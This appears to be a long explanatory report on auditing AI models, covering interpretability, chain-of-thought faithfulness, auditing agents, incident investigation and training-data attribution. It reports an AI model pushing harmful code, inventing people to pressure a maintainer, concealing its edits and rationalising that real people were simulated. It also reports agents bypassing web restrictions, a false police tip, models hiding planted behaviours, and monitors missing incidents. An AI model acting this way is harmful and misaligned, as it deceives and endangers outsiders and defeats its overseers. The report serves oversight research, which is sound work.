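The activity in the last row is the sum of the two features, so the model is processing something about reward models as well as the recipe. An auditor looking only at neuron 3 could not tell the two topics apart.

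Researchers label each of the autoencoder's features by reading the texts on which it is most active, and these labels can mislead them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same goal in Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 and found one feature that became active whenever the model acted on the goal. In the original Llama, that feature had responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text. An auditor who relied on those texts might have labelled it "chemistry" and missed its link to the goal. The replication also addresses a doubt about the original game, in which Anthropic had trained both the model and the autoencoder on the planted documents, so the method might have depended on that training. The replication used a standard autoencoder that had never processed them.

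*Circuit Tracing* describes a way to trace how features lead to an answer. Researchers build a stand-in for the model by replacing some of its parts with more readable components trained to imitate them. For a given question, they then draw a graph of which features strengthened or weakened which others, all the way to the output. Anthropic used this method to find the two routes to 95. Because the graph describes the stand-in, its accuracy depends on how well the stand-in imitates the model, and researchers need to confirm it by changing the same features in the real model.

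In 2025 Anthropic justified this effort by stating that neurons rarely correspond cleanly to human concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues cast doubt on that in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They found that a description in terms of neurons can be as sparse as one in terms of autoencoder features, and they traced calculations through the neurons directly.

If this finding holds for the largest models, auditors could skip the autoencoder and avoid the errors it introduces. They would still need white-box access, and someone would have to work out what each neuron does.

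### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is much easier to read than internal features, and a second AI system can check it in large volumes. It helps an auditor only if it reflects what led to the answer.

Researchers commonly use hints to test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one option, such as a remark that the user favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

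*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available parameters, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

These figures do not prove that models have become more candid since 2025. Three methods of scoring the same cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The rate also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a logic-puzzle experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

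Another approach is to delete written steps and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models this way. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, deleting a single step changed the answer less than 18% of the time. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which had extensive training in reasoning, the figure was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks, but 24% on medical questions. A low figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a written step can contribute to the answer even if deleting it alone changes nothing, like the recent move in the phone example.

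The reasoning of newer models is not necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports tests in which a second model read Astra's chain of thought and judged, among other things, whether a hint had influenced the answer. The second model did worse with Astra than with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them almost empty. But in a test that used health questions with a patient's opinion as the hint, the gap remained even when the chains were long. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, while the written reasoning justified them in a way that looked independent of the opinion.

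However, Astra's final answers to those health questions mentioned the patient's opinion more often than its predecessor's did. Young found the opposite pattern in the open models, where keywords pointing to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. An auditor who reads only the reasoning or only the answer can therefore miss evidence in the other.

No single test covers every way in which written reasoning can mislead. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways and match each with a test:

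| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification | Add a hint and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
| Writing helps the model compute, but the words do not describe the computation | Delete or alter steps and check whether the answer changes |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Reword the reasoning and check whether performance drops |

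A review of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026 found that none reported a full set of such tests. The reviewers also want qualified outsiders to see the raw reasoning, because nobody can check a developer's scores without it. Until then, an incriminating reason in a chain of thought is useful evidence, but its absence proves little.

### Agents as auditors

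A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. AI agents, which are models that can use tools and work through a task in many steps, can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent played the 2025 game with chat, data search and interpretability tools. It found the planted goal in 13% of attempts, and it tended to fixate on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They had used this game while developing the agent, so it may succeed less often on other models.

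Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a broader test of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They trained the models not to confess, then ran an agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this above 50%. These were black-box tools that used another model to write a wide variety of prompts for the audited model.

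One of these tools has the audited model write the user's side of a conversation. A model trained to praise only Anthropic's staff wrote messages such as "I'm working at Anthropic on AI safety". The agent sent them back as if they came from a user, saw the model's sudden enthusiasm and identified the hidden behaviour.

White-box tools helped less on average, although one raised the success rate from 0% to 88% on a model with a hidden opposition to AI regulation. The low average partly reflects the agents' skill, because they often used a good tool too rarely or could not pick out the relevant feature from a long list. It doesn't contradict the results of the 2025 game, because none of the 13 sets of tools included a search of the training data.

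The scoring was generous because the agent could submit up to ten guesses and succeeded if one was right. If an auditor gave a developer ten suspected faults and nine were imaginary, the developer would waste a lot of work investigating them, and the success rate does not reflect this.

Agents can also find evidence without making it clear in their summaries. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's release audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. An agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher had two hours to judge the results. The researcher identified all five models correctly, although the agent's summary and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had flagged incriminating conversations for the other two, but these were hard to spot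 among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

### Planted goals and natural ones

All these success rates come from faults that researchers planted. Critics can fairly object that planted faults are easier to find than faults that arise by accident in ordinary training. The 2025 teams succeeded by finding a handful of documents that explained the fault, and Anthropic concedes that a real fault may have no such source.

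How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily auditors find it. In AuditBench, models that had learned their behaviour from documents were much easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations. Auditors' success rate with planted behaviours therefore may not apply to faults that nobody planted.

A planted goal is also easier to find by comparing models, because the models used for comparison are known not to have it. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted three objectives in each of two models, including promotion of an invented dessert brand. It subtracted the activity that could be explained by features shared with a set of reference models, then looked for new features in what remained. Suppressing those features cut the planted behaviour from 100% to zero and left ordinary answers unaffected. Faults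 that were not planted may be harder to find this way. Developers who use similar training methods may produce similar faults, and the subtraction could then remove the activity that an auditor needs to find.

Planted goals can also be harder to find than natural ones, because researchers train the models to conceal them. In the Llama replication, two questioning techniques that had sometimes worked in the original experiment almost never worked after this training. A flaw that a model hasn't been trained to hide may show up in ordinary conversation.

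Planting a goal in a model lets researchers measure how much an audit misses, and they have no good substitute for it. When a fault arises naturally, they can count only the problems the auditor found. Tests are most informative when a method fails, because if it can't find a planted goal, there is little reason to trust it to find an unknown one. A success shows only that the method is worth trying on real models.

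Developers have started to do that. Anthropic used its agents in the audit of Claude 4 and found notable behaviours that nobody had planted. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to complete a user's task. It also reported that the model's internal activity indicated it recognised these actions as transgressions at the time, which an auditor could not have learned from the actions alone.

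Audits of real models are also harder to interpret if the model recognises the test. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator review the audit conversations with interpretability tools. In 43% of them, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, internal activity suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice it made. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, outsiders cannot tell how much to discount a good audit result.

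## AI agents on real websites: reconstructing and reporting incidents

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people while describing them as characters in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given it a hacking exercise with a live internet connection. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) introduces the institute's attempt to explain the model's behaviour. It appeared on 23 October, the same day as Anthropic's own assessment. Both deal with an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it.

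### How the institute noticed

In a UK AISI exercise, AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

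On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped every run within about an hour. The behaviour had started on 25 July, and nobody had been monitoring the exercise as it ran. The alert came from general network monitoring, which might have missed an agent that did the same things without Tor.

Staff then went through all 122 runs, using software to scan the transcripts and experts to read them:

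| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. An investigator who read each log separately would have missed this connection. Because the runs were connected, it would be wrong to conclude that Mythos 5 misbehaves in about a fifth of such exercises.

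### What the logs could settle

The transcripts contained the agents' commands, the responses and the models' written reasoning, which was enough to establish what happened and in what order. They were also more reliable than the public record, because when someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

The logs were much less useful for working out why it happened. In August the institute could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real. The agent's written reasoning was evidence of what it understood, but the tests with hints showed that such reasoning is not proof.

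Some of the text in a log may not come from the model under investigation. Developers often provide only a summary of a model's reasoning, written by a second model. When the institute later re-ran the incident with summarised reasoning, between 15% and 45% of transcripts contained a refusal to continue, depending on the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, who describe the investigation in the technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), think the summarising model wrote these refusals. The original log also contained a refusal, which a reader could easily have taken as a sign that Mythos 5 had second thoughts.

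### Replaying the incident with the facts changed

Investigators can test a possible cause with a replay, restarting the agent from the same point with one fact changed. If the agent behaves differently, that fact probably mattered. They have to repeat each version many times, because a model's responses vary.

The institute's replays worked as follows:

1. Software condensed the transcript into a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the harmful code. Agents on long tasks routinely continue from such summaries, because a model can process only a limited amount of text.
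2. The researchers edited the summary. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones and then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.
3. In one set of replays, the model continued its task for up to 50 turns. Another model invented the responses to its commands, so nothing reached the internet.
4. In another set, the researchers asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

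After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 replays that included all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 replays.

With only 25 replays, the true attack rate under that instruction could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. That is still far below the plausible range for a result of 25 out of 25, which is 86% or higher. Facts about who would be harmed made no measurable difference, but a direct prohibition stopped most attacks. The institute had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told. Such an instruction would probably have helped, but it failed in three of 25 replays, which is too often to rely on it.

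This last comparison comes closest to isolating a single change. The 16 clarifications were added in random combinations, so the results do not show their relative importance. The replays also differ from the incident because even the version without clarifications used the more neutral wording.

### Why the model continued

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", interpreting the evidence to favor the conclusion that would let it finish the task. They collected 15 kinds of bad argument models gave to claim that the maintainer was simulated. For example, in 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence, although many human programmers keep such a file. It also argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so this route must be the intended one.

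All the bad arguments were for the maintainer being simulated. That is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the maintainer was human, and people arguing for a true conclusion have less need of bad arguments. Two other findings are more persuasive. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than the other models tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its attack went on, although in 18 of 25 replays the new evidence suggested the maintainer was human.

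The model Claude Opus 5 made those judgements about the evidence, classified the replays and simulated the outside world, so any blind spot it shares with Mythos 5 could affect the results. The researchers suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks regardless of whether its reasoning was sound. They call their evidence indirect because they lack details of the training. An investigator would need those details, which Anthropic has, to test the explanation.

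### Whether newer models behave better

The institute also built 100 simulated exercises to find out how common the behaviour is. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not go through with an attack:

| Model | Tried to deliver | Main reason for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|
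| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 might attack if attacking were easier. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret, because 89% of its runs included a statement that the responses to its commands were fabricated.

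Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility far more often that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The institute's data cannot separate the two effects.

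The two accounts agree on the basic facts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also counts nine of 43 runs with unsanctioned actions, and it calls the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Both teams worked from the same transcripts and shared their findings, so their agreement is not fully independent. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, is to review the incident separately.

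The institute has promised tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can block actions during an exercise, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to treat going beyond the task's scope as the only way to complete it. Agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt was only part of the cause.

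### Searching old records

Once investigators know what an incident looks like, they can search old logs for similar ones. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute scanned about 40,000 past transcripts containing almost four million messages.

Such a search can miss incidents, as Anthropic's did. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises and found three in which Claude had broken into real systems. An outside partner had built those exercises, and a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet, although its instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR. Those transcripts contained a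 fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected the 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding the four incidents again is weak evidence that the search works. A method that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it widened the search. Anthropic could test the method better by planting invented incidents among the transcripts, as researchers plant goals in models. An agent's stated reasons can also mislead a reviewer that relies on them. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its own monitor would probably not have flagged one of these incidents, because Mythos 5's faulty reasoning made its actions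 look acceptable.

### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers less dramatic conduct on real websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its web tool. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and called the impact minimal.

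Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (October 2026) describe one case in more detail. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Detecting and reporting it took two months, which the police called "unacceptable".

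The harm was small, but the delay matters because the police were unlikely to discover the source themselves. The message looked like ordinary junk to them, and only Anthropic's records could connect it to Claude. Logs can help reconstruct an incident, but they can't stop one if nobody reads them for two months. In August, Anthropic had announced a classifier to address this problem in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The classifier blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October review, Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

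Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot check whether the impact was minimal.

### Public databases of incidents

Two public collections try to track incidents across the industry. The AI Incident Database, online since 2020, relies on people to submit reports, most of them news articles. Editors check that each report describes harm or near harm involving an AI system, and they group reports of the same event under one number. The database passed 1,000 incidents in 2025. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than the year before.

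The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to search the world's news and sort events by industry, type of harm and other features. The OECD calls an event an incident if it led to harm and a hazard if it could plausibly have done so. The rejected code would probably be a hazard under that definition, whereas the AI Incident Database also accepts events that nearly caused harm. The two collections' totals are therefore not comparable.

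Both collections depend on what journalists cover. The false tip existed for two months before any reporter could write about it, and it became news because Anthropic disclosed it. A faulty credit score that slightly disadvantages thousands of people may never produce an article. The count can rise because AI is causing more harm, because more people use it, or because newspapers have become more interested. Neither collection records how often the systems were used without trouble, so neither can be used to calculate how frequently incidents occur per use.

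### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps. The main rules in the EU and California set short deadlines:

| Rule | Who must report, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to a national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
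| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice specifies 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Article 73 will have little effect until the EU's delayed rules on high-risk systems start to apply. Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and SB 53 since January 2026.

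These laws probably did not require anyone to report the events of July. The EU duties cover serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property or breaches of fundamental rights. SB 53 covers injuries from a loss of control, as well as cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. Mythos 5 deceived a stranger rather than its developer, and nobody was hurt. The public learned of the attempt because the institute chose to publish it.

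The reporting deadlines also start when a company learns of an incident. If the false tip had been reportable under SB 53, Anthropic would have had 15 days from when it discovered the tip to report it, no matter how long the discovery took. A company that rarely reads its logs can go years without reporting an incident and still comply, so reporting requirements achieve little unless companies must also monitor their systems.

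### The comparison with aviation

Supporters of incident reporting often point to aviation, which has separate systems for accidents and near misses. In the United States, airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents immediately, and the board investigates with its own legal powers. Pilots can report near misses confidentially to a programme NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

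Confidential reporting would suit AI, since most of the events disclosed in 2026 were near misses. Investigators of AI incidents have one advantage over air crash investigators, because they can restart the same model hundreds of times with the facts changed.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. A pilot usually knows when two aircraft have nearly collided, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report an incident involving a web form. METR also lacks the safety board's legal powers. It has wide access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff for its investigation of the earlier break-ins, but the agreement lasts eight weeks and extending it requires Anthropic's consent.

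### Does publishing punish the candid company?

Critics say publishing incidents harms the companies that look hardest for problems. A company that searches 481 million transcripts and reports four break-ins gets worse headlines than one that doesn't search. New York's hiring law gave employers the same incentive not to look.

The objection is sound for simple counts, because the number of incidents a company reports depends on its diligence as well as its models. But it is a poor argument for secrecy. The police in Philadelphia could hardly have dealt with a false tip without knowing it was false. Silence is also becoming riskier. Järviniemi and colleagues cite disclosures by OpenAI, Meta and Google, and an investigation in which the research group Transluce found traces of rogue agents on a public website.

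Companies could make the counts fairer by publishing how many transcripts they searched and how they searched them. A better comparison comes from an outside body that puts every company's models through the same test. In the institute's live exercise, only one OpenAI model took any of the 19 actions, and it took two, which made the problem seem almost entirely Anthropic's. In the 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 still did worst, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came second, and all of Anthropic's newer models did better than GPT-6 Astra.

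## Which data a model learned from: OLMoTrace and the EU's public summaries

The UK AI Security Institute suspected that training was partly to blame for Mythos 5's conduct, but only Anthropic had the details needed to check. Outsiders lack such details for almost every leading model. Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) calls training data "one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets". A few developers publish all their training data, and their models show how much an auditor can learn from it and what stays uncertain even with full access.

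### Looking up an answer in the training data

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the training data of its OLMo language models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that highlights the parts of a model's answer that appear word for word in this data and shows the documents that contain them. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

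Reading that much text for every answer would take far too long, so the researchers built an index called a suffix array. They treated every position in the training data as the start of a passage that runs on to the end, and sorted all these passages alphabetically. If the training data were only "the cat sat on the mat", the index would have six entries:

1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
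4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

Suppose the model writes "the cat slept". In alphabetical order, this phrase belongs between entries 5 and 6. The longest match is always at the start of one of the two neighbouring entries, in this case "the cat" in entry 5. The software finds the phrase's place by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half where the phrase cannot belong, and repeating. Even with trillions of entries, this takes about 40 steps.

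For a whole answer, OLMoTrace works as follows:

1. Starting from each token of the answer, it finds the longest passage that also occurs in the training data. It drops passages that run past the end of a sentence or lie inside a longer match.
2. It keeps the passages with the rarest wording, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To measure rarity, it multiplies together how common each token is in the training data.
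3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, by how well they fit the user's question and the model's answer.

In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds on average.

In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, "was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace showed ten training documents that contain the same wording. For most documents of this kind, the user can open the original web page and judge whether it is reliable.

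The match does not prove that OLMo learned the date from any of these pages. Thousands of other pages may give the date in different words, and OLMo might have written the same sentence without these ten. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as the cause of an answer, or as evidence that it is true. The ranking can't show which documents OLMo learned from either, since it measures only whether a document is about the same subject. Another AI model rated 63% of the top-ranked documents relevant.

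A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence, because a model can reuse a text with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. Every new name interrupts the match and leaves short fragments that many documents share. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than another method.

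### Training again without one example

The direct way to find out whether a document shaped a model's answer is to retrain the model without that document and compare the results, which researchers call leave-one-out retraining. Doing this for every document in OLMo's training data would take 3.2 billion training runs. Training data attribution methods are meant to estimate the outcome without retraining.

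The best-known method uses influence functions, which come from statistics and which Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017:

influence = −∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example)

- L is the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text. The query is the output that the auditor wants to explain, and the example is one document from the training data.
- ∇L(example) is a gradient, a list with one number for each of the model's parameters. Each number gives the rate at which the loss on the example rises as that parameter increases.
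- ∇L(query) is the same list for the query. The raised T means that the calculation multiplies this list, entry by entry, with the result of the other two terms and adds up the products.
- H is the Hessian, a table that describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the parameters move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the pull of one example into an estimate of how far the parameters would move.

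The result estimates how the loss on the query would change if the example counted for slightly more in training. A negative number means the example helped the model predict the query. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) writes the formula without the minus sign because it estimates the effect of removing the example.

A model with one parameter, θ, can illustrate this. It predicts the same waiting time, θ minutes, for every customer of a shop, and its loss on a customer is ½(θ − wait)². Ten past customers waited 6 minutes on average, so training on them sets θ to 6. An auditor wants to know how two of those ten affected the prediction for a new customer, who waited 8 minutes.

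The gradient for each customer is θ minus the wait, which gives −2 for the new customer and −9 for a past customer who waited 15 minutes. H is 1, so the influence is −(−2) × 1 × (−9) = −18. Each past customer has a tenth of the total weight, so removing this one should raise the loss by about 1.8.

| Customer removed | Influence | Estimated change in loss | Real change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
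| Waited 15 minutes | −18 | +1.8 | +2.5 |
| Waited 3 minutes | +6 | −0.6 | −0.61 |

Without the 15-minute customer, the average falls to 5 and the loss on the new customer rises from 2 to 4.5. The estimate gets the direction right but the size wrong, because it assumes that the effect of a tiny change continues in a straight line, and removing one customer in ten is a much larger change. Removing one document in billions is a tiny change, but large models bring other difficulties.

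One is the amount of computing and storage required. For a model with a billion parameters, H has a billion times a billion entries, and nobody can store or invert such a table. The simplest workaround leaves H out and compares the two gradients directly. Other methods, such as TrackStar and K-FAC, replace H with a smaller approximation. The software still has to compute a gradient for every document it scores, so Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of about five million sentences instead of their whole collection.

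The formula also assumes that training has brought the loss to its lowest point, but developers usually stop earlier. Even exact retraining can give a misleading result. If ten pages state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, so each appears to have no influence even though together they taught the model the fact. The result also depends partly on chance, because two training runs on the same data do not produce identical models.

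### How well the estimates predict real retraining

Researchers can check an attribution method by removing random parts of the training data, retraining the model, and comparing the real changes in its outputs with those the method predicted. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a common score for this comparison, the rank correlation between the predicted and real changes. A score of 1 means the method put the changes in exactly the right order, though the sizes it predicted may be wrong, and 0 means its predictions are no better than guessing.

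The best results on this test come from *MAGIC* (2025), a method by Ilyas and Engstrom. It reached a correlation of 0.96 on a small image classifier, where existing methods reached 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it reached 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. In both cases the researchers removed a random 1% of the data.

The Gemma test covered only the examples that taught the model to follow instructions, a small collection compared with the text from which a language model first learns. MAGIC also requires a lot of computation. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), it needs a separate pass back through the full training run for every output that someone wants to explain. That paper proposes spreading a fixed amount of computation over many outputs. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites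 several studies of methods that need less computation and can handle large models, in which the estimates only weakly matched the effects of real changes to the data.

Auditors often care more about whether the method finds the right documents than about the size of an effect. Results on this have been disappointing. TrackStar's developers found that an ordinary keyword search was better than TrackStar at retrieving documents that state a given fact. Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found the supporting documents among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. These results do not prove that the estimates were wrong, because a model may not have learned a fact from the documents that state it most clearly.

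Sindlinger and colleagues designed an experiment to remove that doubt. For a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they trained one model on all the data and another without the sentences that convey the fact, and checked that only the first preferred the correct answer. They then tested whether influence functions identified the sentences that had made the difference. They did the same for four points of English grammar, with training sets of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

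On average, the high-influence examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or grammatical form in question. How often they did depended on the method, the model's size and the kind of knowledge. The largest of these training sets was about 800 times smaller than OLMo's. An author could not yet rely on such a method to prove that her book had shaped a chatbot's answer, and she would need the developer's parameters and data to try it.

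### Testing whether a text was in the training data

A writer or publisher usually has neither, and often just wants to know whether the developer used a particular text. Tests for this are called membership inference attacks. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the original method, which trains several imitation models, some with the text and some without it, and checks which group the real model resembles. Imitating a leading language model would cost too much, so many tests instead measure how well the model predicts the text word by word, on the theory that it does unusually well on text it was trained on.

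The signal is faint because large models train on enormous collections and go through most texts only a few times. The results are also easy to misread. A news article may be predictable because it repeats stock phrases or quotes a famous speech, even if the model never trained on it. If a tester compares old articles that might be in the training data with articles published too late to be included, the newer ones will contain unfamiliar names and events, and the test may detect only the difference in date.

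*OLMo-Detect* (2026) addresses this second problem using OLMo's open data. It compares texts from the training data with outside texts matched for quality, date and wording, and applies 15 kinds of membership test to four models. A second version drops the matching, so researchers can see how much of a test's apparent success comes from differences in quality, date and wording.

A weak test gives little evidence about a single text but more about many texts together. Suppose a test flags 15% of the texts a model trained on and 10% of the texts it did not. If there was a 50% chance beforehand that the model trained on a particular text, a flag raises that chance to only 60%. Among 1,000 articles, the test would flag about 150 if the developer had used all of them and about 100 if it had used none. If the results for different articles are independent, chance would normally change these totals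 by only about ten.

That conclusion depends on the 10%, but a publisher has no good way to measure that figure for its own articles, because it would need the same model trained without them. "Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data" (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection.

Other evidence is stronger. If a chatbot reproduces several paragraphs of an article word for word, coincidence is an implausible explanation, although the model may have learned them from a copy on another website. A publisher can also prepare a test in advance by generating 1,000 random strings of characters, hiding one on its website and keeping the rest secret. If a later model had not learned from the published string, there would be only a one in 1,000 chance that it would assign that string the highest probability of the 1,000. This test doesn't work for texts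 that are already online, and a developer may filter such strings out.

### What the EU makes developers publish

Outsiders depend less on such tests if developers have to disclose their sources. The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content it used for training, so that copyright holders and others can enforce their rights. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a three-part form for this summary.

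The first part names the developer and the model, and lists the kinds of content with their approximate amounts. For text, the developer ticks one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. OLMo's 4.6 trillion tokens would fall in the same box as a collection of 2 billion.

The second part covers the sources of the data:

| Source | What the developer must publish | What can stay secret |
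|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link of each large dataset; a general description of the others | Names of the smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for what kind of content | The licensors and their works |
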